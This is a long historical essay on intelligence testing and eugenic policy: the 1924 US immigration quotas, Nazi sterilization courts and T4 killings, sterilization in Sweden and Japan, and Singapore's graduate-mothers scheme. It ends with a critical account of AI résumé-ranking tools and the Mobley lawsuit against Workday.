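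Brigham then ranked the countries. By his figures, 67 percent of recruits born in England scored above the native-born average, compared with 14 percent of those born in Italy and 12 percent of those born in Poland. The English recruits had the advantage of speaking English. Calling himself "a novice in the field of anthropology", Brigham also estimated how much "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood each European country contained, and declared the Nordic race superior. For the racial theory he relied on Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race* and on the judgment of Charles W. Gould, a campaigner for racial purity who had suggested and sponsored the study.

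Yerkes wrote in the foreword that Brigham had done a service to psychology, to sociology and "above all to our law-makers", and had presented "not theories or opinions but facts". Yet the book included the racial percentages, for which Brigham himself apologized.

Brigham wrote that even if all immigration stopped, American intelligence would go on declining unless the country prevented "the continued propagation of defective strains in the present population". The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Inventing the SAT* connects this fear to his later work on testing young people. He led the development of the SAT, a college entrance test first given in 1926.

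### How the 1890 census did the selecting

Congress had already limited immigration before Brigham's book appeared. A law of 1921 gave each nationality an annual quota equal to 3 percent of its members living in the United States at the 1910 census. The Immigration Act of 1924 cut this to 2 percent and went back to the census of 1890, with a minimum quota of 100. The two formulas were:

- 1921: quota = 0.03 × residents born in that country, counted in 1910
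- 1924: quota = 0.02 × residents born in that country, counted in 1890

A nationality that was equally numerous in both censuses lost a third of its quota, while one that had grown sevenfold between them, as the Italians roughly had, lost about 90 percent. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 a year to under 4,000, and Germany's from about 68,000 to 51,000. Large-scale immigration from southern and eastern Europe had begun only around 1890, so the act could restrict it without naming any unwanted European nationality. The act also barred nearly all Asians, but it set no quotas for the Western Hemisphere.

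Supporters of using the 1890 census argued that most white Americans descended from earlier immigrants, and that a count of foreign-born residents in 1910 ignored those descendants. But the 1890 count represented them only crudely, and from 1929 the government based the quotas on the estimated national origins of the whole white population instead.

The act selected immigrants by country of birth, which even by Brigham's figures was a poor proxy for intelligence. A third of the English-born recruits scored below the native-born average, and about one in eight Polish-born recruits scored above it. The quotas suited legislators who wanted fewer Italians, Poles and Jews, whereas those who cared mainly about intelligence and trusted the tests would have wanted to test individuals, as Goddard had proposed.

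Eugenicists did advise Congress. Albert Johnson, who chaired the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization, appointed Harry Laughlin, the author of the model sterilization law, as the committee's "expert eugenics agent". Laughlin compared each nationality's share of the inmates in prisons, asylums and similar institutions with its share of the population, and told the committee that recent immigrants were a biological burden. His method was seriously flawed because it did not account for age. Most immigrants were adults, and so were most inmates, so an immigrant group could look worse than the native-born because it had a smaller share of children.

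### Whether the tests mattered

The psychologist Leon Kamin and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in the 1970s and 1980s that the tests helped bring about the 1924 act. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Gould wrote that speakers in the congressional debates continually invoked the army results. In *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983), Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein checked the record and found that Congress had taken almost no notice of intelligence testing. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had found the sequence of events suspicious, wrote on Econlib (2011) that this article changed his mind. According to Davis (1983), Samelson had also objected in a review of Gould's book that no psychologist testified before Congress.

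The order of events supports the skeptics. Congress required immigrants to pass a literacy test in 1917 and introduced quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. Restrictionists could already complain, without help from psychologists, that many southern and eastern Europeans could not read. King's *A Less Intelligent Class* contrasts illiteracy rates of 5.1 percent among Germans and 1.1 percent among the English who arrived between 1899 and 1909 with the rates for Italians, Jews, Poles and Slovaks. The tests could at most have helped to move the quotas' base year from 1910 to 1890.

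Snyderman and Herrnstein are probably right about the tests. Their search of debates and hearings misses what members read in newspapers or heard in private, and Yerkes plainly hoped that legislators would read Brigham. But this shows only that the tests could have had an influence, whereas Gould made a specific claim about what was said in the debates. Their finding does little to rule out the influence of eugenics more generally, because psychologists were not the only people bringing it to Congress. Laughlin worked with the committee for years and relied mainly on counts of inmates.

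Even if the tests only made restriction respectable and did not cause it, they still did harm. Facing History and Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* describes Brigham's book as confirming what many people already believed and so helping to justify discrimination. Opponents of the quotas now had to answer a Princeton professor's data as well as prejudice.

Scientific support for a policy is also hard to withdraw. In *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups* (1930), Brigham wrote that existing tests could not be used to compare national or racial groups, and that his own study was "without foundation". He had come to doubt that the army examinations could be combined into a single scale, and he accepted that tests in English were unfair to people who had grown up speaking another language. His retraction did not affect the law, which had never formally rested on his book. Congress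 kept national quotas until 1965, so they were in force when Jews tried to leave Germany and Poland in the 1930s.

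## Sterilization courts and killing by questionnaire in Nazi Germany

On July 14, 1933, less than six months after Adolf Hitler took office, his government passed the Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases. American sterilization laws mostly reached people in institutions, but the German law applied to the whole population. Doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under it by 1945, more than six times the American total. In 1939 the regime also began killing psychiatric patients, whom it selected using a short form.

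### The law and its courts

The law listed eight hereditary conditions as grounds for sterilization: congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic-depressive illness, epilepsy, Huntington's disease, blindness, deafness and serious physical deformity. Severe alcoholism was a ninth ground, although the law did not call it hereditary. According to the English text in the Virginia Holocaust Museum's *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), a court could order sterilization if, based on medical experience, there was a "great probability" that the person's children would have serious hereditary defects.

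The person concerned, a public health doctor or the head of an institution could apply for sterilization. A hereditary health court, made up of a local judge and two doctors, then decided by majority vote in a closed session and gave its reasons in writing. The doctor who had filed the application could not vote on it, and neither he nor the court's doctors could perform the operation. Anyone facing sterilization had a month to appeal to a higher court, and surgeons had to wait for its ruling. After that the police could use force. The amended text of the Reichsgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Verhütung erbkranken Nachwuchses* (1933) shows that by February 1936 the government had cut the time for appeals to 14 days.

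This procedure protected few people, though on paper it was much fairer than California's, where an official in Sacramento might approve a superintendent's request on the day it arrived. The courts' doctors often judged people without examining them, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Sterilization Order for August Alzen*. The historian Robert Proctor counted nearly 4,000 appeals in 1934, of which 3,559 failed.

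The government later added rules to the law that required doctors to report patients, and it could fine doctors who did not. According to a University of Oregon summary of the historian Henry Friedlander's figures, there were 388,400 reports in the first two years. Directors of health institutions sent 35 percent of them, public health officials 21 percent and other physicians 20 percent. Many reports never led to a hearing, but almost every hearing ended with an order to sterilize. In 1934 the courts issued orders so quickly that surgeons could carry out only just over half of them.

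Friedlander estimated that surgeons sterilized about 300,000 people before the war and 75,000 during it, a total slightly below the usual estimate of 400,000. Hundreds of women died from the operation, which was far more dangerous for them than for men.

### What counted as feeble-minded

More than half of the sterilization orders between 1934 and 1936 were for congenital feeble-mindedness. Schizophrenia accounted for about 25 percent and epilepsy for 14 percent. Doctors diagnosed feeble-mindedness partly with a printed intelligence questionnaire, which covered school knowledge and arithmetic but also had a section on "general moral ideas".

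*Forced Sterilization* reproduces part of the form a doctor filled in for Anni Wündsch at a Hamburg psychiatric hospital. He asked her why people save money ("To achieve something") and what she would do if she won the lottery (furnish a nice apartment). She gave "carelessness" as the opposite of bravery, which is a reasonable answer. She hoped to have a small cigarette and flower store. The doctor called her "feeble-minded from birth" and described her femininity at length as a symptom. Surgeons sterilized her in April 1935.

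A court could discount good evidence when it conflicted with the test. August Alzen, a farmer's son from near Koblenz, was 24 and serving as an army laborer when the court in Siegen took up his case in 1937. He had failed the intelligence test, and the judges wrote that he could not solve the simplest arithmetic problems. When his employer praised him, the judges answered that his tasks were "evidently purely mechanical in nature". When his father blamed the school, they replied that Alzen had learned nothing since leaving it either, which they treated as a sign of a hereditary defect. They ordered his sterilization, but the army kept him for nearly three more years.

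People who answered the questions well could still be sterilized. In borderline cases the courts looked at *Lebensbewährung*, or how a person had coped with life. For men this mainly meant holding a job, and for women keeping house and raising children. Sexual freedom counted against women especially. On these grounds a court could declare someone feeble-minded even if they showed no lack of intelligence. In principle a good record could also have saved someone with a low score, but Alzen's case shows how easily a court could explain away such a record. Helmut L., a Hamburg man who had taken to the road at 16, told an examiner that he read everything he could get hold of. The city's court ordered his sterilization in 1938, partly because he made a "peculiar" impression, according to an exhibition panel from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2022).

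The standard also changed with the labor market. After 1937, rearmament left Germany short of workers, and officials began to treat anyone who could work as useful and therefore exempt, and sterilizations declined. If the courts had been measuring heredity, a labor shortage should not have changed their diagnoses.

The regime also allowed abortions on eugenic grounds and, in October 1935, barred people it considered hereditarily unfit from marrying healthy partners. The 1933 law did not authorize sterilizing people because of their race, but officials had doctors sterilize the mixed-race children of Germans and French colonial soldiers who had occupied the Rhineland.

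### Doctors, scientists and American examples

The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, a leader in his field, the physician Arthur Gütt, who directed public health affairs, and the lawyer Falk Ruttke wrote the official commentary that guided doctors and judges on the law. USHMM's *The Biological State* names the same three men as co-authors of the law itself. A court that was unsure what the law meant therefore relied on guidance from people who had campaigned for it or helped to write it.

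Many doctors wanted the law and pressed for a harsher version. In 1932 Prussian health officials drafted a bill for voluntary sterilization. *Psychisch kranke Bürgerinnen und Bürger als Opfer von Eingriffen in körperliche Unversehrtheit* (Rose, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a study of psychiatric patients from the city of Bochum, reports that the medical chamber of Westphalia called for compulsion on March 25, 1933, nearly four months before the government adopted it. Nearly all of Germany's better-known geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists sat on the courts at some time. The regime had helped produce this agreement among experts by expelling Jewish scientists and doctors from universities and public health care and silencing its critics.

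The drafters of 1932 also drew on the American Harry Laughlin, whose model law Virginia had copied. *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (1933), published in the American journal Eugenical News, described the new German law as "clean-cut, direct and 'model'". American eugenicists could now cite Germany, just as German officials could cite California. Some American newspaper editors worried that the Nazis would use the law against Jews and political opponents. But visiting eugenicists tended to admire the courts, and one of them, Lothrop Stoddard, thought the judges almost too conservative. Germany also had its own tradition of "racial hygiene", for which the physician Alfred Ploetz had set out a program in 1895, so the American laws probably did more to make sterilization look normal than to suggest the idea.

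The evidence available to these experts was weaker than the law required. Franz Kallmann, a psychiatrist who had worked in Rüdin's institute, traced 13,851 relatives of 1,087 patients with schizophrenia from a Berlin hospital. Benbassat (2016), in *Kallmann Syndrome*, reports that 16.4 percent of the patients' children had the disease, compared with 0.85 percent of the general population. This large difference suggests that heredity matters, although Kallmann could not fully rule out the effects of upbringing. But about five in six of the children did not have schizophrenia, which is hard to reconcile with a "great probability" of illness. A defender of the law could reply that it covered other serious defects too.

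In 1935, before publishing these results, Kallmann proposed going further and sterilizing patients' relatives who were not ill but showed minor anomalies. Because sterilizing only the sick does little to remove a recessive gene, anyone determined to remove it has a reason to look for healthy carriers. Kallmann, whose father had converted from Judaism, emigrated to the United States in 1936.

For decades after the war, German courts generally regarded sterilizations like Alzen's as legitimate medical care rather than persecution. His mother did obtain compensation for the death in Dachau of her husband, whom the Nazis had imprisoned for undermining morale.

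### Three marks on a form

In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorizing Philipp Bouhler, the head of his private chancellery, and Karl Brandt, his doctor, to let selected physicians grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients. He backdated it to September 1, the day the war began. Doctors had already begun killing disabled children that summer. The first victim, an infant whose parents had petitioned for his death, died in July, and in August the Interior Ministry told doctors and midwives to report newborns with severe disabilities. Historians call the program to kill adults T4, after its Berlin headquarters at Tiergartenstraße 4.

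According to the historian Peter Sandner, Herbert Linden, an Interior Ministry official, sent the country's psychiatric institutions registration forms on which staff had to enter each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and ability to work. The form also covered race, citizenship and family medical history, and staff had to describe the patient's work in detail, according to German History in Documents and Images' *T4 Registration Form (1939/1940)*. A second form covered the institution's buildings, beds and staffing. Brandt testified at his Nuremberg trial that staff filled out the questionnaire whether or not a patient worked, according to a transcript published by Harvard Law School.

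T4 recruited forty doctors as assessors, most of them successful psychiatrists. T4-Denkmal's *The registration form procedure* describes how headquarters sent copies of each form to three of them. Each marked a black box on the form with a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for life. Lifton notes in *The Nazi Doctors* that they could also enter a question mark or a comment, most often "worker". If the three disagreed, a senior doctor decided. The assessors worked from the paperwork and did not meet the patients. They processed more than 200,000 forms and selected about 70,000 people, roughly one in three. T4 staff killed those selected with carbon monoxide in six converted institutions.

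The three assessors gave independent opinions, but all of them read copies of the same form, so if an institution had underrated a patient's work, all three repeated the mistake. Their agreement showed only that they read the form in the same way. Hohendorf (2002) lists the official criteria as hereditary illness, incurability and inability to work. A doctor cannot establish any of these reliably from a few lines written by someone else, and inability to work may depend on whether the institution offered any.

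A patient's chances of survival also depended on how thoroughly the institution filled out its forms. Rose and colleagues cite regional research showing that Westphalian institutions that reported a larger share of their patients also had a larger share transferred. Four of them reported between 92 and 99 percent of their patients. In the summer of 1941 officials moved 2,890 patients out of Westphalia to intermediate institutions, and 46 percent of these patients died in the gas chamber at Hadamar in Hesse.

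T4 put great effort into hiding its killings. *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords* (Hinz-Wessels, Fuchs et al., 2005) draws on nearly 30,000 patient files that had turned up in an archive of the East German secret police. One file concerns Gertrud R., whom T4 staff killed at Brandenburg in July 1940. Hartheim, an institution in Austria, notified her former husband of her death and pretended to have cared for her. He kept asking for her jewelry, and two other families were missing valuables from the same transport. The theft could have exposed the program, and T4 eventually called in a police detective, who checked 56 jewelers, dentists, pawnbrokers and secondhand dealers.

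Rumors spread anyway. After public protests, most famously by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, Hitler halted the gassing of patients on August 24, 1941. Doctors and nurses continued the killing less visibly, with starvation and drugs. Of the patients Rose and colleagues traced from Bochum, 44 died at Hadamar in 1941, but 77 died in 1943 and 93 in 1944. Heart disease and tuberculosis were the most common causes of death entered in the files.

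### From patients to camp prisoners

The criteria on the form had never applied equally to Jewish patients. In 1940 officials gathered them in separate institutions and sent them to be killed as a group. One Jewish man from Bochum left a Dortmund institution that September for Wunstorf, a collection point for Jewish patients. He probably died at Brandenburg, months before the main transports from Westphalia began.

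In 1941 T4 doctors started visiting concentration camps to select prisoners, under a program with the file code 14f13. At first they looked mainly for people too ill to work. But they filled in the forms for many Jewish prisoners without even a token examination, copying the reasons for arrest from the camp files. The doctors were now recording politics or ancestry on forms designed for a diagnosis, and the prisoners they selected were killed.

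T4 staff then took their methods to the death camps of Operation Reinhard, where the Nazis murdered most of the Jews of occupied Poland. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2023) describes the perpetrators of the patient murders as the experts in those camps. Christian Wirth, the office manager at Hartheim whom the detective had questioned about the missing jewelry, became the first commandant of Belzec. The Nazis needed no assessors or forms in the camps, because they had marked entire communities for death.

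### How much followed from the 1933 law

Historians disagree about how directly sterilization led to murder. Friedlander saw sterilization, the killing of patients and the Holocaust as stages of a single policy of excluding people whom the Nazis considered biologically inferior. Rose and colleagues also describe Hitler's 1939 note as the next escalation. Other accounts put more weight on the war and money, since the state wanted hospital beds and did not want to pay for patients who could not work.

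There is a strong case for continuity between sterilization and killing in ideas and habits. Psychiatrists had spent six years reporting patients to the authorities and sorting them by diagnosis and usefulness, often without examining them. Brandt and another senior official testified after the war that Hitler had favored killing the incurably ill as early as 1933 but thought the public would not accept it. They had good reason to blame Hitler, but their testimony is consistent with what he told the head of the Nazi doctors' organization in 1935, that he would deal with the asylums if war came.

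But the 1933 law did not authorize killing. It was a published statute with hearings and appeals, whereas T4 rested on a secret note, and the regime dropped a draft euthanasia law in 1940. A sterilization court was supposed to predict the health of a person's future children, while a T4 assessor judged whether the patient was worth keeping alive.

The two programs also selected largely different people. Of the 366 Bochum patients included in the killing transfers, only 49 had also faced official sterilization, and the files document the operation in 40 of those cases. The patients were about 44 on average when officials first moved them. Many had presumably spent years in institutions, where they were unlikely to have children, and the authorities could postpone sterilization for people who entered voluntarily. The overlap would probably have been much larger if T4 had mainly been a way to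 finish the courts' work.

Other countries also sterilized people on eugenic grounds but did not go on to kill them. In the United States, the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published a proposal in 1942 by Foster Kennedy, of Cornell University, to kill intellectually disabled children aged five or older, but no state adopted it. Sterilization laws made it easier to think of some lives as worth less than others, but in Germany that judgment led to mass murder only under a dictatorship at war.

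## Selective population policies in Sweden, Japan and Singapore

Germany's sterilization courts operated under a dictatorship and had police to enforce their orders. Sweden passed its first sterilization law in 1934 as a parliamentary democracy, and Japan passed one in 1948 under a new democratic constitution. Singapore's ruling party tried to change which women had children in the 1980s, when it dominated politics but still had to win elections. Sweden, Japan and Singapore did not write race into their rules, and Swedish and Singaporean officials relied mostly on conditions and rewards.

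### Consent in Sweden

Sweden's 1934 sterilization law applied only to people whom the authorities considered unable to understand the operation, and doctors could sterilize them without consent. A 1941 law kept that rule but required everyone else to apply or to consent in writing. The drafters of both laws ruled out physical force. The 1941 law allowed sterilization on medical, eugenic and social grounds. The medical ground covered women whose life or health would be seriously endangered by pregnancy. The eugenic ground covered people likely to pass on mental illness, feeble-mindedness or another serious disease or defect. The social ground covered anyone plainly unfit to raise children because of a mental disorder or an "asocial" way of life.

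Swedish surgeons performed nearly 63,000 sterilizations between 1935 and 1975, 93 percent of them on women, according to *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935*, the final report of a government inquiry (1997 års steriliseringsutredning). Sweden, with six to eight million people, performed about as many sterilizations as all the American states together, though many of the Swedish women wanted the operation.

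According to the inquiry's report, in May 1937 the chairman of a local poor-relief board visited an elderly couple who were raising their 15-year-old granddaughter and asked them to have her sterilized. The grandfather balked. The district doctor then wrote to the child welfare board, which voted unanimously for sterilization and sent someone to get the grandfather's agreement. The doctor recorded that the girl was backward and that her mother was in a mental hospital, but he also wrote that the application really arose from her evenings at dance halls with boys. She had not yet had her first period. The papers sent to the National Board of Medicine, which decided such cases, listed the grandfather as the applicant. The girl was sterilized, and the file contains nothing she said.

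After 1941, officials could apply pressure in ways that left even less trace. Institutions made sterilization a condition of discharge, and some authorities made it a condition of financial support. Under the abortion law of 1938, a woman who obtained an abortion on eugenic grounds generally had to accept sterilization too, and about 4,000 women did. Refusing might mean staying in the institution or carrying the pregnancy to term, but officials mostly regarded such operations as voluntary because the patient could refuse. An authority that controls something a person badly needs can get her signature without physical force, and the file will then contain an application in her own name.

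The researchers Mikael Eivergård and Lars-Eric Jönsson tried to estimate for the inquiry how common this was. They separately read 1,074 applications and sorted them by the signs of pressure in each file. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Period | Applications | Voluntary | Signs of persuasion | Condition or indirect coercion | Formal coercion | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
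| 1935–41 | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1942–55 | 424 | 24% | 13% | 44% | 13% | 7% |
| 1956–65 | 334 | 56% | 7% | 21% | 5% | 11% |
| 1966–75 | 295 | 85% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

If these shares hold for all the operations, Sweden sterilized about 21,000 people under coercion or something close to it, and just under 6,000 more after persuasion. The estimate is rough. The researchers assumed that anyone living in an institution had agreed in order to get out, which may overstate coercion in some cases. But they worked from files written by officials, and their sample left out the 4,000 women sterilized under the abortion law. The historian Maija Runcis, who read similar files, concluded that hardly any sterilization before 1955 was fully voluntary.

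The later increase in voluntary applications seems real. Files from the 1950s onward describe women who were worn out by repeated births and for whom other contraception had failed. Some had alcoholic husbands. After 1976, when only the person to be sterilized could apply, sterilizations rose to about 8,000 a year, roughly five times the earlier average.

Almost every party in parliament had supported the laws. The Board of Medicine urged doctors and institutions to send in more applications to sterilize people classed as feeble-minded, and in its 1947 guidelines it promised that feeble-mindedness would fall significantly within a couple of generations. Gunnar Dahlberg, the head of Sweden's own institute for race biology, had already questioned this. In 1948 the Board itself warned in a circular that many cases were not hereditary, and that people sterilized young as feeble-minded had quite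 often developed normal or much higher intelligence a few years later. But it left the 1947 guidelines unchanged until 1975.

In 1947 the parliamentary ombudsman criticized the practice of making discharge depend on sterilization. The Justice Ministry asked other authorities for comments, but the inquiry found no sign that parliament or the government did anything more. A scandal in 1950 over sterilizations at an institution called Bodaborg probably had more effect, and operations in institutions fell sharply soon afterwards. By then doctors and social counselors were increasingly using the law to help women who wanted no more children, which may explain why legislators left the coercive provisions in place for another quarter of a century. The last two operations without consent in the researchers' sample date from 1971.

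The journalist Maciej Zaremba brought the program to wide attention in August 1997. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sterilization Effort in Sweden for Racial Purposes Is Revealed*, reported that Swedish governments had sterilized 60,000 women to rid society of "inferior" racial types. The inquiry's findings do not support that description. Officials sometimes cited being a *tattare*, a label for Travellers, as a reason for sterilization, and the inquiry estimated very roughly that 600 to 700 applications used the word. But it found no sign that officials had singled out the Sami or the Roma. They mostly selected people who were poor, dependent on the authorities or supposedly of low intelligence, which required no racial theory. In 1999 parliament set compensation at 175,000 kronor for each person sterilized against their will.

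### Targets and deception in Japan

The stated purposes of Japan's Eugenic Protection Law of 1948 were to "prevent the birth of inferior descendants" and to protect mothers' lives and health. Japan was short of food after the war, and the bill's sponsors included doctors and a socialist campaigner for birth control. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the bill without opposition. The law also permitted abortion on certain grounds, which probably helped it survive, because anyone who proposed to rewrite it risked a fight over abortion.

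The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress* (2024) sets out how the law worked. A doctor could sterilize a person with their consent if they, their spouse or a fairly close relative had one of a list of hereditary conditions. Leprosy was also a ground, although it is an infection. For people with certain diseases, a doctor could apply to a prefectural board for permission to sterilize them without consent. By 1952 the Diet had changed "may" apply to "must", much as Harry Laughlin had wanted for California. In 1952 the Diet also allowed the boards to approve the sterilization of people whose mental illness or intellectual disability was not hereditary, if a guardian agreed. The law's main argument, that sterilization prevented inherited defects, could not justify these operations.

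Unlike Sweden, Japan allowed doctors to use force to sterilize people. In 1953 the Health Ministry told prefectural governors that doctors could use physical restraint, anesthetics or deception when this was truly unavoidable. The ministry also set targets. In 1954 it complained that the prefectures were far behind their plans, and in 1957 that they were performing fewer operations than it had budgeted for. Targets like these give officials a reason to look for more people to sterilize, whether or not more people fit the criterion.

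An operation could count as voluntary even if the patient had not consented. One plaintiff in the Supreme Court case was a man deaf from birth, whose wife had lost her hearing through an illness at the age of three. In 1960, soon after their wedding, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors ended her pregnancy and sterilized her. They treated the mother's consent as the couple's own. Another plaintiff, who had cerebral palsy, was 12 or 13 when doctors sterilized her in 1968 under the provision for non-hereditary conditions.

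Japan's government acknowledges about 16,500 forced sterilizations and 8,500 with consent, according to CathNews' *Japan's top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024), but lawyers for the victims consider many of the 8,500 "de facto forced". A 2023 Diet report found that the youngest patients were nine years old, and that doctors had told some people they were having a different operation, such as appendix removal.

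Disability campaigners drew international attention to the law at a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, and in 1996 the Diet removed the eugenic provisions and renamed the law the Maternal Health Act. For more than twenty years afterwards, governments maintained that the operations had been legal and that they owed victims no compensation. The UN Human Rights Committee recommended compensation in 1998, and Japan replied in 2006 that it was not considering any. The Diet offered each victim 3.2 million yen only after victims sued in 2018.

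On July 3, 2024, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the sterilization provisions had violated the constitution's guarantees of individual rights and equality from the start. It also refused to let the state invoke a 20-year time limit on claims. That October the Diet raised compensation to 15 million yen for each person sterilized and added 5 million for spouses. The constitution took effect in 1947, and the law was in force under it for 48 years, in a country with elections, independent courts and a free press.

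### Graduate mothers in Singapore

Singapore's government had spent years trying to reduce births. *From "Stop at two!" to "Have three if you can afford it!"* (Wagner, 1990) describes how it promoted sterilization, charged higher hospital fees for later births, and gave large families lower priority for public housing. The government also gave fourth and later children lower priority in primary school registration. Births fell from 4.66 per woman in 1965 to 2.07 in 1975, about enough to keep the population stable, and kept falling.

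In August 1983 Singapore's Prime Minister, Lee Kuan Yew, argued that educated women were having too few children. In *Talent for the Future* (Lee, 1983), he reported that women aged 35 to 39 had 3.5 children on average if they had no educational qualifications and 1.65 if they had tertiary education. He cited Thomas Bouchard's studies of identical twins raised apart as showing that 80 percent of a person's performance was inherited. He predicted that competence would decline within 25 years and said, admitting some exaggeration, that there would then be only one graduate for every two in 1983.

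The 80 percent figure could not support that forecast. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a particular population that is associated with their genetic differences. It does not divide one person's performance into inherited and acquired parts, and a high figure does not show that two groups with different schooling differ for genetic reasons. Lee conceded part of this when he noted that East and West Germans had the same genes but very different economies.

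Lee also estimated that Singapore would lose about 400 of its 2,000 graduates a year because graduates were having too few children to replace themselves. The estimate assumes that graduates come only from graduate parents. Yet a few minutes earlier he had said that many of the able students of the 1960s and 1970s had parents who never went to school.

The standard formula gives a rough estimate of how large the genetic effect could have been. It calculates the change in average ability over a generation by multiplying heritability by the difference in ability between the average parent, counted once for each child, and the average adult. The estimates here use the education levels Lee projected and the family sizes he reported, and assume that everyone married someone with the same level of schooling. If heritability were 80 percent and schooling ranked people perfectly by ability, average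 ability would fall by about a sixth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 IQ points. If heritability were 50 percent and the correlation between schooling and ability were 0.6, it would fall by about one point. Better schools could easily offset a change of that size.

In 1984 Singapore's government gave the children of university-educated mothers priority in admission to primary school, according to Jom's *I'm gifted*. It also offered S$10,000 to poor women under 30 with little schooling if they agreed to be sterilized after their first or second child. Officials had long used school places and sterilization to limit births in general, and they now applied these measures according to women's education.

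Singapore's offers were voluntary. A woman who turned down the money lost nothing, whereas a Swedish patient who refused sterilization might remain in an institution. But S$10,000 was several months' income for a couple poor enough to qualify, and the government offered it only to women whose children it did not want. The school priority also disadvantaged other families, because each place it secured at a popular school was unavailable to another child.

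The scheme did not mention race, but few Malay women had degrees, so the priority mostly benefited Chinese families. Wagner reports that by the late 1980s the government was openly concerned that the Chinese were having too few children to replace themselves while the Malays were having enough.

Lee's speech set off a long public argument about whether a mother's education determines her child's intelligence, according to *Uplifting Fertility of Better-Educated Women* (2017). In the December 1984 general election, the ruling party's share of the vote fell by more than ten percentage points, to below 70 percent. *Parliamentary General Election 1984* reports that many people considered the graduate mothers scheme a major reason. Voters had other complaints, including a proposal to make them wait longer for their retirement savings, so it is not known how much of the loss the scheme caused.

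Three months later the education minister, Tony Tan, said he would ask the cabinet to abolish the school priority. The Straits Times (1985) reported that he saw the crucial question as whether graduates would have more children simply to get the priority. The newspaper's editorial welcomed his recommendation and noted how much resentment the policy had caused. The government dropped the priority that year.

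Singapore continued to favor educated mothers after 1987, when it began to encourage larger families generally with the slogan "Have three, or more if you can afford it". Wagner shows that a generous form of tax relief remained open only to working mothers who had passed at least three O-level school exams or the equivalent. For a second child under 12, a qualifying mother who earned S$40,000 a year could deduct S$7,500 from her taxable income, while a mother with the same earnings but fewer passes could deduct S$1,500.

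## Software that ranks job applicants

Singapore's government announced which exam passes qualified a mother for tax relief, and voters could argue about them. People who apply for jobs online, by contrast, seldom learn which criteria an employer's software uses to score them, or whether any software scored them. In 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's hiring platform, and the company's customers made more than 27 million job offers. These figures come from a Workday witness whom plaintiffs cite in a lawsuit against the company, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). With about 13 applications for every offer, recruiters have good reason to want software to help them decide which applications to read first.

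### From a résumé to a sorted list

A ranking tool first parses the résumé, breaking it into fields such as job titles, employers, dates, degrees and skills. It does the same with the job posting and compares the two. A simple tool counts overlaps, so an applicant who shows seven of the ten skills in the posting scores 70 percent. Newer tools convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measure how close the two lists are. An applicant who "looked after key clients" can then get credit for "account management". Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from both documents and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Each employer decides whether to turn it on.

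With a matching tool, whoever wrote the job posting has set the criterion, perhaps by copying the last posting. The developer of a trained score sets the criterion by choosing which outcome to predict, such as whether a recruiter opened an application or whether the applicant got an interview or a job. A model learns from old applications which résumé features went with that outcome, then ranks new applicants by their estimated chance of it. A model trained on past hires predicts whom the employer would have hired, which is only a proxy for who would do the job well, and it repeats the employer's old mistakes.

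Recruiters' clicks are easier to collect but even less closely related to what the software is meant to predict. A recruiter who works down a list of 1,000 names may stop after 50. The applicant in 300th place then gets no click because the recruiter never saw the application. If the developer treats the missing click as a lack of interest, the next version of the model will again rank similar people low.

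Ranking software can discriminate by race or sex even when both are left out of the data, because other fields carry much of the same information. Amazon trained an experimental tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and that Amazon had abandoned it.

Still, developers can get very different rankings from the same records. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman trained a conventional model on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The people it chose for interview were more likely to get the job than those the recruiters chose, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers then gave a bonus to the kinds of applicants the company had seldom tried,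 since interviewing them would provide more new information. This version also did better than the recruiters and chose a more diverse group than they did.

### Mobley's allegations against Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used its screening tools, and that all of them had turned him down. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and his finance degree is from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. One job at Hewlett Packard allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

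Mobley claims that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing staff and so reproduce their biases. He also alleges that the tools can infer race and age from details such as an applicant's college or graduation year, and that personality tests on the platform screen out people with depression.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin considered whether these allegations, if true, would be enough for a lawsuit. In the U.S. District Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she rejected Workday's argument that laws against discrimination by employers did not cover a software vendor. She held that a vendor can be an employer's agent, and liable in its own right, if the employer has handed it a task that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. But if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the employer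 has made the decision itself, so the spreadsheet's maker is not liable.

At the hearing Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly supplies a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer that didn't know about the screening could not be shown to have discriminated intentionally. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be. This is a persuasive argument for treating vendors as agents, though it remains to be proved whether Workday acted as one.

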